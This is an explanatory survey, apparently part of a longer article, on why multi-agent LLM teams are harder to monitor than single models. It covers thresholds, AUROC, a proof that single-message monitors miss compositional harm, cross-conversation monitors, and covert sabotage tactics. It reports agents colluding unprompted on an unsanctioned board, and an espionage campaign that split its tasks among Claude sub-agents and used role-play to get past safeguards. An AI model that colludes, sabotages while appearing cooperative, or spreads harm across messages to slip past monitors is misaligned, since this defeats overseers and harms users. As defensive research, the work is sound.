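# Why monitoring a multi-agent LLM team for malicious members is harder than monitoring a single model

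## Teams of language-model agents and how single models are monitored

An LLM agent is a large language model with software that lets it act, including tools for running code or searching the web, a memory, and a way to send messages. Organisations increasingly run several agents together, each with its own job. This is a multi-agent system, or team, and each agent is a member. Teams can do work that is too large for one agent. But one member can also spoil the others' work, or two members can do harm together, while everything each of them writes looks ordinary. A monitor is a system that watches a running team for such behaviour and raises alarms or blocks actions.

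Checking the members one by one is not enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a team of safe agents is not necessarily safe as a whole, and that a team still has all the weaknesses of its individual agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, require a team to have at least two participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. By this definition, five interacting agents running on one model are a team, but a single agent that drafts, criticises and corrects its own answer is not.

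### A coding team of five

Suppose a company wants a password-reset page for its web shop and gives the job to five agents. A planner splits the job into tasks. One coder writes the page that customers see, and another writes the server code behind it. A tester runs the result and reports what breaks. A reviewer reads the changes and decides whether they go into the product.

Team members differ mostly in the text they are given. Each starts with written instructions that set out its role, such as planner or tester, and a list of tools it may use. The coders may edit files, the tester may run programs, and only the reviewer may merge changes. Each member also has its own context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, so one coder knows about the other's work only from messages and the files they share. Those files are the team's shared workspace and also a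 communication channel, because a comment in a file reaches every member that opens it, even one that the comment's writer cannot message directly.

Real products look much like this. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, describes a lead that hands out work, teammates with separate context windows, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. It also contains a small warning about checks between members. A teammate in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. (The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the tool's normal permission prompts.)

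Such teams quickly produce more than a person can read. Carlini had 16 agents work on one codebase, and over nearly 2,000 sessions they wrote a 100,000-line compiler (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). Martin and colleagues (2026) ran one lead agent and 999 helpers for 28.7 hours to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

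A team's communication structure is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the three kinds that most of the literature uses. In a centralized team, a single coordinator splits the task and collects the results, so the coders would hear only from the planner and report only to it. In a decentralized team, the members talk as peers, see one another's messages and settle questions by discussion or vote. A layered team has ranks, so the planner and reviewer would direct and integrate the subtasks that the coders and tester carry out.

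A team's structure matters for monitoring because it determines where messages pass. In the centralized version of the coding team, a monitor placed at the planner sees every message, but a malicious planner controls everything the others are told. In the decentralized version, no member has that much power, but no single member's mailbox holds the whole conversation. Many working teams mix the two structures. Anthropic's product has a lead, but teammates also write to each other directly. The simpler "subagents" in the same tool mostly return a result to whichever agent called them. Agents seem to be better at this simpler arrangement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers.

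### How a moderator handles a single model

The usual safeguard for a single model is a moderator, which is a classifier or language model that judges one text at a time. OpenAI's moderation service, a typical example, gives each text an overall yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm, violence and advice on illicit acts. The developer decides what score is high enough to act on. In general, a moderator computes a score *s*(*x*) for a text *x* and flags the text when *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ. Raising τ reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through.

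Companies often choose the threshold τ based on the rate of false alarms they can tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic uses to protect its models from jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. In their experiments, the researchers set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

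That work also gives an early indication of why teams are hard to monitor. The older system judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers found answers that looked innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had one classifier read each answer together with its prompt. Hired testers then found serious breaches about half as often, at 0.009 per thousand attempts instead of 0.019, although the lower figure rests on only two breaches. Even with one model, the verdict depended on how much of the exchange the classifier could read. This was easy to fix because everything relevant was in one conversation.

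Moderation of this kind assumes that a text has one author, who is the one to stop, that the text holds all the evidence, and that a careful reader can see the harm in it. The coding team can break all three assumptions. A coder may write a bad line because the planner misled it. Two changes may be harmless separately but damaging together, and if each is word for word what an honest coder might have written, a judge that sees only one cannot distinguish it from honest work. A reset link that never expires is a serious security flaw, but it is not harassment, violence or anything else on OpenAI's list. Xie and colleagues remark that conventional moderators often miss malicious behaviour when it is spread over several members.

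Monitoring can also miss messages between agents because of where the checks run. According to *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build agents with its software, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. In a coding team where work passes from planner to reviewer, the software would check the customer's request and the reviewer's final answer, but not what the coders and the tester wrote to each other in between. Tool checks do run mid-chain, but only on tools to which a developer has attached them. OpenAI advises developers to put validation right next to any tool that can change something.

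### How a member becomes malicious

A malicious member pursues a hidden goal that works against the team's task. The simplest way to create one is to write the hidden goal into its role instructions. Xie and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a ready-made team in which one role exists to use up as many paid tokens as possible. The malicious members in their experiments stay fluent and in role throughout, and do damage in ways such as arguing for a defensible but inferior solution or delaying the work with needless checks.

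Outside content can also make an honest member act maliciously. A coding agent that looks up documentation on the web, for example, may find a page with instructions aimed at agents and follow them. Yang and colleagues distinguish this external attacker, who never joins the team, from attackers who control a member, come in as ordinary users, or control shared infrastructure such as the message router or the monitoring system. An attacker who controls the monitoring system is a problem for every design that assumes a trustworthy monitor.

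Team members can also misbehave without an attacker. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had designed these agents as a team, but they became one in Yang and colleagues' sense when their outputs began to affect one another. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that at least one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. The episode is good evidence that agents can collude unprompted, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would have caught them because,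 as Anderson also points out, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these evaluations.

Colluding members are two or more malicious members that each do part of a harmful plan. An infected member is honest but repeats or acts on what a malicious member told it. The two can look the same from outside. For example, if a coder asks the tester to skip a check and the tester skips it, the record shows the same behaviour whether the tester was colluding or just doing what it was asked.

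A team can do harm even without a malicious member if its user is malicious. Anderson describes a hacking group that had some agents divide a campaign into benign-looking subtasks and other agents carry them out.

### What a monitor can see

A monitor's view is the part of a team's activity that it can observe. A narrow view covers a single message. Wider views cover one member's whole history, every message from every member, or the assembled result, which for the coding team is the merged program.

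Monitors also differ in how much they can see. Xie and colleagues assume a defender who knows the task and reads what the members write but has no access to their role instructions, roughly like a customer who has bought a finished team. An operator who runs the team can also see what members do by watching their tool calls. In the Fermat project, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

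A monitor can also read a model's internals, the numbers that pass through the network while it writes. Cunningham and colleagues already do this for single models, because a simple classifier that reads these numbers needs almost no compute. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) extends the idea to a group. Several agents discuss a decision in public for four rounds, and some of them may be colluding. For each agent *i* and each round *t*, the monitor reads the public message and the internals behind it, and computes a score *s*<sub>*i,t*</sub>. After every round it combines all the scores so far into one risk value *R*<sub>*t*</sub>, and it raises an alarm the first time *R*<sub>*t*</sub> exceeds a threshold τ. Single-model moderators use the same threshold rule, but here the score covers the whole group and builds up over time, and the monitor must also name the agents it suspects, which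 a single-model moderator doesn't have to do.

Only someone with access to the running model can use such a monitor, which excludes most companies that rent their models from a provider. Yang and colleagues observe that a central monitor that sees everything can detect and trace more, but it gathers sensitive information in one place and requires everyone to trust it. A monitor with a narrow view avoids these problems but cannot report on interactions it does not see.

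### Measuring a monitor

Suppose researchers run the coding team 1,000 times, planting a malicious member in 100 runs and none in the other 900. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious member present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All members honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious runs that the monitor flags. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 malicious runs has a recall of 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. If the same monitor flags 45 of 900 harmless runs, its false-positive rate is 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, in this case 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

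Precision and F1 depend on how common malicious runs are in the test. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs had a malicious member, the same monitor with the same two rates would raise about 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones, and precision would drop to about 14%. An F1 score from a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor estimate of how the monitor would perform in a deployment where attacks are rare.

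All these numbers also depend on the chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the monitor in the table gave only flags, not scores, its AUROC would be 0.875.

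Moderators for single models have similar performance summaries. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which ranges from 0.95 for sexual content to 0.64 for threatening harassment. These results are from 2024 and cover texts in which the harm is visible in the text itself.

Attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the malicious goal was reached. If the planted member succeeds in 60 of 100 runs without a monitor, and in 15 of 100 when the monitor halts every run it flags, the attack success rate falls from 60% to 15%. Operators care about this figure most. A good result against one kind of malicious member may not hold for another. In tests with *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for security experiments on teams, a language-model monitor with a threshold of 0.5 cut attack success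 by 60 percentage points against compromised members but not at all against colluding ones.

Comparing attack success rates across papers is risky, however. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of teams and found 13 that compute the rate themselves, using different units and definitions of success. One may count messages, another members, and another whole runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that a 60% rate may describe quite different events in two benchmarks.

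### Does the failure need a team?

An attack may succeed against a team for reasons unrelated to its being a team. Teams are harder to monitor than single models only if some failures depend on the interaction between members. Yang and colleagues offer a way to sort these failures.

An inherited effect is a single-agent weakness that occurs in a team. The coder that obeys a malicious web page would also have obeyed it working alone. An interaction-amplified effect is possible with one agent, but other agents make it more likely, more widespread or longer-lasting. This happens when that coder copies the page's instructions into the shared plan and the second coder follows them too. A composition-induced effect appears only when several agents' contributions combine. For example, one coder might make the server record every request in full, a common aid to debugging, while the other makes the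 folder of records readable from the web so that the tester can open it. Each change is defensible on its own, but together they publish the customers' new passwords.

Structurally multi-agent effects concern a property that exists only among several members, such as the reviewer's independence from the coders. If a coder and the reviewer secretly agree that certain changes will pass, the reviewer is no longer independent, even if every change so far has been sound.

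To tell inherited, amplified and composition-induced failures apart, one repeats the attack without the interaction, either by running the agent alone or by cutting the channel between two members. An inherited failure stays much as it was, an amplified one shrinks, and a composition-induced one disappears. The test does not work for collusion, because a reviewer running without the coders has nobody to collude with. In such cases, Yang and colleagues ask for a comparison that keeps the team and varies the relation in question, such as the same five members with and without the secret understanding.

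Few researchers make these comparisons. Of the 44 evaluations, 21 concern failures that a single agent could also show, and only six of those include a single agent for comparison. Thirty-six study something with no single-agent counterpart (many do both), and 12 of those vary the relation itself. Much of the literature therefore shows that attacks on teams succeed but leaves open whether the team contributed to their success.

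In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same 12 tasks, in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. On all 12, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. When a bank asked for ways to earn more from consumer loans, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In the software tasks, members solved their own pieces in isolation and no member kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. The failure therefore depended on working as a team, but it did not require a malicious member. It is less clear which part of teamwork caused it, because going from one agent to many changes the roles, the instructions and the amount of discussion all at once. The size of the effect also depended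 on the model. The gap in ethics on the consulting tasks was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agentic work.

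## Harm that appears only when messages are combined

In the password-reset example, the customers' passwords leaked only because one coder's full request records ended up in a folder that the other coder had made public. Two papers prove that separate checks cannot rule out this kind of failure. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes each agent by its capabilities and allows rules of the form "A and B together give C". If one agent has A and another has B, neither can reach C alone, but the pair can. A map that only links one capability to another misses this danger, because neither A nor B leads to C by itself. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) counts a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. It constructs two families of agents, α<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub>, … and β<sub>1</sub>, β<sub>2</sub>, …, each safe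 on every input when it runs alone. The pair α<sub>*i*</sub> and β<sub>*j*</sub> is unsafe exactly when *i* = *j*. An evaluator could therefore test α<sub>7</sub> with a hundred β agents other than β<sub>7</sub> and find no problem.

These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often real teams fail this way. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* also points out that several agents together can be treated as one bigger agent. Monitoring the whole team is then a single-agent problem, but a far larger one. In the paper's bounded setting, an evaluator can determine whether a team of *n* agents is safe by following it for *N*<sup>*n*</sup> steps, where *N* depends on the agents' limits. If *N* were 1,000, the evaluator would need to follow one agent for 1,000 steps and a team of five for 10<sup>15</sup>.

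### Why a stronger moderator does not help

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, work out exactly when a monitor that reads one message at a time must fail. In their setting, *K* members each contribute a piece *x*<sub>*i*</sub> to a shared workspace, and a final member assembles the pieces into an object *C*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*K*</sub>). Let *v*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) be what the monitor sees of piece *i*, and let *h* be 1 for harmful content and 0 for harmless content. An attack is "locally benign" when

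*h*(*v*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = 0 for every *i*, and *h*(*C*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*K*</sub>)) = 1.

To get past a monitor, a piece must be harmless by itself and about as common in honest work as in malicious work. Suppose honest coders make the folder of records public in 1% of projects, and a malicious coder always does. The change does no damage by itself, but a monitor that flagged it every time would catch every malicious run while falsely flagging 1% of honest projects.

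Total variation distance measures how far apart two such sources of messages are. Take any set of possible messages, and compare the chance that a harmless run produces a message in that set with the chance that a malicious run does. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any choice of set can give. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of message *x* in harmless runs and *Q*(*x*) its probability in malicious runs, then

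TV(*P*, *Q*) = max<sub>*A*</sub> |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ Σ<sub>*x*</sub> |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

The distance is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same message. If the monitor sees only whether a coder made the folder public, the distance in the example above is 0.99.

Now consider any monitor that reads a single message and flags *x* with probability φ(*x*), a number between 0 and 1. Its true-positive rate is Σ φ(*x*)*Q*(*x*) and its false-positive rate is Σ φ(*x*)*P*(*x*). Subtracting gives

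TPR − FPR = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> φ(*x*) [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)].

The best the monitor can do is to flag every message that is likelier in malicious runs and no others. The sum then equals the total amount by which *Q* exceeds *P* on those messages. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, *P* must exceed *Q* by the same total on the remaining messages, so each total is half the sum of the absolute differences. That is the total variation distance, and therefore

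TPR − FPR ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

The derivation makes no assumption about how the monitor arrives at φ, so the same limit applies to a small classifier, the best available language model and a panel of security experts if they all read the same single message. A better model may get closer to the limit, but only changing what the monitor sees can raise it.

Suppose two members each post one random bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance. In harmless runs the bits are independent, and in malicious runs they always agree. A monitor that sees only one member's bit cannot distinguish the two kinds of run, but a monitor that sees both can do better than chance because the bits differ only in harmless runs.

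| Bits posted | Probability in harmless runs | Probability in malicious runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A monitor that reads only one member's bit sees 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whether or not the run is malicious, so the distance is 0 and no rule does better than guessing. For a monitor that reads both bits, the distance is ½ × (¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼) = 0.5. It can reach this limit by flagging every run in which the bits agree. This rule flags all malicious runs and half of the harmless ones. If the members repeat the exercise ten times and the monitor flags only runs in which all ten pairs agree, it still catches every malicious run and flags only 1 in 1,024 harmless ones, while a monitor that reads one member's ten bits still does no better than guessing.

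Checking every message with the single-message monitor and raising an alarm if any is flagged catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the distance between harmless and malicious messages is 0.02 and the operator tolerates 5% false positives per message. The monitor then catches at most 7% of malicious messages. With three messages and independent flags, it catches at most 1 − 0.93<sup>3</sup> = 19.6% of malicious runs and wrongly flags 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> = 14.3% of harmless ones. Both rates are nearly triple those for one message, but the gap between them has grown only from 2 percentage points to about 5. With twenty messages, the figures would be 76.6% and 64.2%, which would make the monitor useless in practice. Hu and Wang prove a slightly looser limit that doesn't require independence. For *K* messages with false-positive rate α and distance at most ε, raising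 an alarm on any flag catches at most *K*(α + ε) of the attacks, or 21% in the three-message case. Neither calculation covers monitors that score the members jointly, for instance by adding up small deviations across the team.

### What happens when the clues disappear

Nobody has measured the total variation distance (TV) for real agent messages, because there are too many possible messages. AUROC gives indirect evidence because it cannot exceed ½ + TV, so a high AUROC proves that the messages differ. An AUROC near 0.5 is much weaker evidence that they don't, since a better monitor might still find a difference.

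Hu and Wang took a published attack on multi-agent teams, kept the assembled result fixed and varied how many clues were visible in the individual pieces. One monitor raised an alarm when it could trace data from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. Its AUROC was 1.000 when that path was visible and 0.500 when it was not. Another monitor, which used statistical features of one piece at a time, scored between 0.86 and 1.00 when the pieces looked odd, but about 0.60 when they read like ordinary text.

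They then repeated the comparison on AgentDojo, a benchmark other researchers built to test agents against malicious instructions in the content they read. AgentDojo includes its own trained detector, so the result does not depend on a weak monitor they built themselves.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One message, clues still present | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| One message, clues gone | about 0.50 |
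| All messages joined into one text, clues gone | about 0.50 |
| How the messages relate to one another, clues gone | 1.000 |

The top row shows that splitting an attack does not by itself defeat a monitor. An AUROC of 0.82 implies a distance of at least 0.32 between harmless and malicious messages, which is large enough for a monitor to use. Joining the messages did not help once the clues were gone, because the detector looks for suspicious text and the joined text contained no more of it than the pieces did. The view in the bottom row scores whether the messages can be grouped and ordered into a single object. This attack needs exactly that coordination, so the perfect score is weak evidence about attacks that combine messages in some other way.

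A defender would prefer a monitor that needs no knowledge of the attack. Hu and Wang trained one only on the combined output of harmless runs, to flag departures from the usual pattern. With no attacks in its training data, it reached a mean AUROC of 0.874, but it caught only 25% of attacks when the threshold was set for 5% false positives, and 6% at 1%. It also relied mainly on how much the combined output resembled program code, and the harmless output in this setting contained none. When the researchers gave it honest programming work, its AUROC fell to 0.090, meaning it nearly always ranked the honest code as more suspicious than the attack. A company therefore could not use it to monitor the coding team.

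High scores for single-message monitors also need checking. On R-Judge, another benchmark of agent safety, Hu and Wang got an AUROC of 0.940 from a classifier that used only the length of each record. The AUROC fell to chance when they matched the lengths of harmless and malicious records.

### Why seeing everything is still not enough

Hu and Wang also ran the full attack 50 times on each of four open models. Without a defence, it succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Neither the single-message monitor nor the one that traced data changed these rates when the attack's individual pieces revealed nothing. For one model on which all 50 attacks succeeded, they tried monitors with progressively wider views, aiming for a 5% false positive rate each time.

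| Monitor | Reads all pieces? | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message monitors | No | 0 |
| Monitor of the full record | Yes | 0 |
| Language model that tries to reconstruct the hidden content | Yes | 6 |
| AgentDojo's trained detector on the full record | Yes | 10 |
| Checkpoint that knows how to restore the content to readable form | Yes | 50 |

The failures in the middle rows have a different cause from those in the top row. A monitor that sees only single messages lacks the information to detect the harm, however skilled it is. The full record contains that information, so the bound for single messages no longer applies. But the monitor still has to find the form in which the harm is recognisable, for example by comparing both members' bits.

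A more capable monitor could therefore help here. The language model in the test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had one attempt per run and already called 76% of the attacks suspicious, against 34% of the harmless runs. That false-alarm rate is far too high, but the 42-point gap is much larger than guessing would produce. The count of 6 is so low because the researchers scored the model's proposed reconstructions rather than its suspicions, and it also produced convincing reconstructions for harmless runs.

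A company could not install the checkpoint that blocked everything, because the researchers gave it instructions in advance for restoring the content. They included it to show that detection was possible in principle. With only 50 runs, the result is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 7.1%.

All the main experiments used three pieces within a single session, and the harm was always a program that sends data to an outsider. The attackers did not adapt to the monitor. It is unclear whether the numbers carry over to longer attacks. In a side test with ten pieces, the single-message monitor recovered and flagged 90% of attacks. Other kinds of harm may have no recognizable form. When the researchers replaced the program with a harmful instruction in plain language, the monitor trained on harmless output scored 0.406. The two coders' leak differs even more from the tested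 case because it has no hidden program to reconstruct. It would probably be most visible in the running shop, where anyone who requested the folder from outside would receive the passwords. Hu and Wang identify finding the right form, in plans, permissions and memory as well as code, as the main open problem.

### An espionage campaign divided among sub-agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude divided the operation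 into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation and assigned them to sub-agents, which did not know the wider purpose.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided whether to escalate, for example from reconnaissance to a break-in. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. The AI sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

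Anderson treats the campaign as a clear example of safety that does not carry over from single agents to a group, and writes that Anthropic's monitoring failed because the attackers had spread the harmful tasks across agents. Anthropic emphasizes role-play more. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and the company says this deception kept them undetected long enough to launch the campaign. Because the attackers used both methods at once and Anthropic has not published what its classifiers flagged along the way, we cannot tell from this case how much the division of labour contributed to their success. The case does show that capable attackers divide work in this way outside the laboratory.

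According to Anthropic, the group was detected because the attack was sustained, which cannot be seen from any single request. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later.) Mapping the full extent of the operation took another ten days. The company has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and begun prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

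### Monitors that judge a sequence of steps

The obvious response is to have the monitor read a whole sequence of steps. Most research on this concerns one agent whose user divides a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, an early workshop paper from 2025, reports that dividing tasks this way cut the refusal rate of GPT-4o, then a leading model, from 50% to 10% in one case. It also reports that language models reading the sequence could tell malicious from harmless intentions with up to 86% accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when unrelated harmless steps were mixed in. More capable models were not reliably better monitors, and neither were groups of models judging together.

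Newer results are better, but they reveal a problem with timing. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of one agent working with a user and tools to test whether a monitor flags a harmful transcript, and when. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it emails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would have no basis, and a flag at message 71 would be too late. The benchmark therefore credits a monitor only if its first flag, at position *t*\*, falls within a harm window, *E* ≤ *t*\* ≤ *O*, where *E* is the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and *O* is the action that completes the attacker's goal.

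The table gives results for divided requests, with one mid-sized open model doing the monitoring and at most 10% false positives.

| What the monitor does | AUROC | Attacks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything so far and rates the overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything so far and rates the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
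| Quotes the relevant passages, then rates the quotes | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole sequence raised detection considerably, but the monitor that rated overall intent had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that had caused no harm. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results. When Pramod and colleagues fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of well-timed flags dropped by about 12 percentage points on average.

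A monitor that reads one message can score as high as 0.904 only if single messages still differ from harmless ones. In these transcripts they do, since sending a phishing email is suspicious whatever came before it, so the score does not contradict Hu and Wang. The benchmark mostly tests divided requests that leave clues in the agent's own actions. In Hu and Wang's hard case, no such clue remains. The collusion experiments in *ORBIT* seem closer to that case, because each colluding agent's actions can look harmless in isolation.

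A monitor's accuracy depends as much on what it judges as on how far back it reads. Pramod and colleagues also tested attacks in which a malicious instruction reached the agent through a tool, for example in an email. The monitor that rated overall intent barely beat chance, with an AUROC of 0.52, while the one that rated the agent's latest action scored 0.985. On most models, however, even monitors that focused on actions wrongly flagged 28 to 48% of the conversations in which the agent declined a harmful request at the first opportunity.

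A monitor can also achieve a low attack success rate by stopping nearly everything. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a monitor to judge each step in context and compares it with earlier monitors. Two of these, which judge whole records, had the lowest attack success rates in the comparison but also blocked most of the safe runs. StepSafe's monitor stepped in exactly at the harmful step in 29.3% of 1,260 unsafe runs and missed 10.9% altogether. The next-best open monitor stepped in at the exact step in 22.1%.

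Some designs give the monitor a model of how attacks unfold. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes ChainWatch, which uses the order of an agent's tool calls to estimate which of six attack stages the agent may have reached. It does this with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of visible events. *AGATE* (2026) instead tracks where information came from and what the user authorised, and carries both from one operation to the next. It runs in the agent's harness, the software that passes on the model's tool calls. The harness is a good place to stop an action, but a call can have effects in other programs or remote services that are not visible from the harness. This approach may therefore have the same weakness as Hu and Wang's data-tracing monitor, which worked only while the path from source to action was visible.

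### Joining evidence across separate conversations

All these monitors read one agent's record, but in a team the evidence may be spread across several. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent's record separately failed when tasks were divided among agents. He adds that, to his knowledge, every current monitoring protocol checks records separately. Even with a single agent, giving the monitor more history may not help. According to Pramod and colleagues, a study by Hills and colleagues had an agent spread a hidden side task over a series of code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept a running account of suspicious signs caught it.

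*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea across many user accounts. In its test case, which resembles the espionage campaign, a supervising model divides a hacking task among sub-agents with separate conversations, and the monitor sees only those conversations. A standard monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as earlier attacks that kept all the steps in one conversation.

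Their own monitor works in four steps. A standard moderator first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers that represents its content, and groups it with the most similar earlier conversations, whichever accounts they came from. It keeps the most suspicious members of each group. If the new request looks suspicious on its own, or the highest scores in its group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone. About 99% of requests see almost no extra delay, because the slow last step rarely runs.

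| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Standard monitor | Monitor that joins conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% of attacks caught, 2.72% false positives | 81.1 to 87.2% caught, 2.35 to 3.09% false positives |
| 100 | 55% caught, 1.47% false positives | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false positives |

A campaign counts as caught here if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests. The gain is moderate, and Brown and colleagues found that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. False alarms would also be a burden at this scale. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would wrongly refuse about 400 conversations. Real traffic would contain a far smaller share of attacks.

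Brown and colleagues also had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months. The testers found that pieces of one attack could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and that old ambiguous examples caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response, but they say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text across accounts.

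Much of this machinery is for finding out which conversations belong together. A company that runs its own coding team already knows that, and could give all five members' records to one judge from the start. However, the judge could no longer treat related work as a useful warning sign. It is suspicious when strangers' accounts keep working on closely related pieces of one problem, but members of an honest team do this routinely.

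## Members that sabotage while appearing to cooperate

Giving one judge all five members' records helps only if the judge can recognise harm in them. A single malicious member can spoil a team's work with messages that are polite, fluent and within its role. Suppose one of the coders writes that the links should stay valid for seven days, because customers complain when links expire. This would be sensible advice for links that confirm a newsletter subscription, but if the links reset passwords, it gives anyone who gets into a customer's mailbox a week to take over the account. A moderator that reads only the coder's sentence must give it the same score in both cases.

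Whether a message is harmful depends on the task. To judge the coder's advice, a monitor has to know what the company asked for, what better options the team had and which of the stated facts are true. In Hu and Wang's experiments, the evidence was scattered over several messages. Here, one message can contain the whole fault, but the monitor lacks the information it needs to judge that message.

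Human organisations have long had this problem. The *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), written by the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, told citizens in enemy-held territory to learn which faulty decisions were normal in their line of work and enlarge that "margin for error". A saboteur who was caught could plead stupidity, ignorance or over-caution. For meetings, the manual recommended raising irrelevant issues, reopening settled questions and urging everyone to be "reasonable".

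### Four covert behaviours

Xie and colleagues study four ways for a member to do damage while staying in role.

**Arguing for a defensible but worse option.** The malicious member keeps recommending an option that meets the task's constraints but is worse than the best result the team could reach. It picks one that is hard to refute and defends it as safer or simpler. The seven-day reset link is an example. An observer sees a colleague with a firm opinion and plausible reasons. A monitor can detect the loss only by comparing the option with the best result, and a monitor that could work out the best result could nearly do the job itself.

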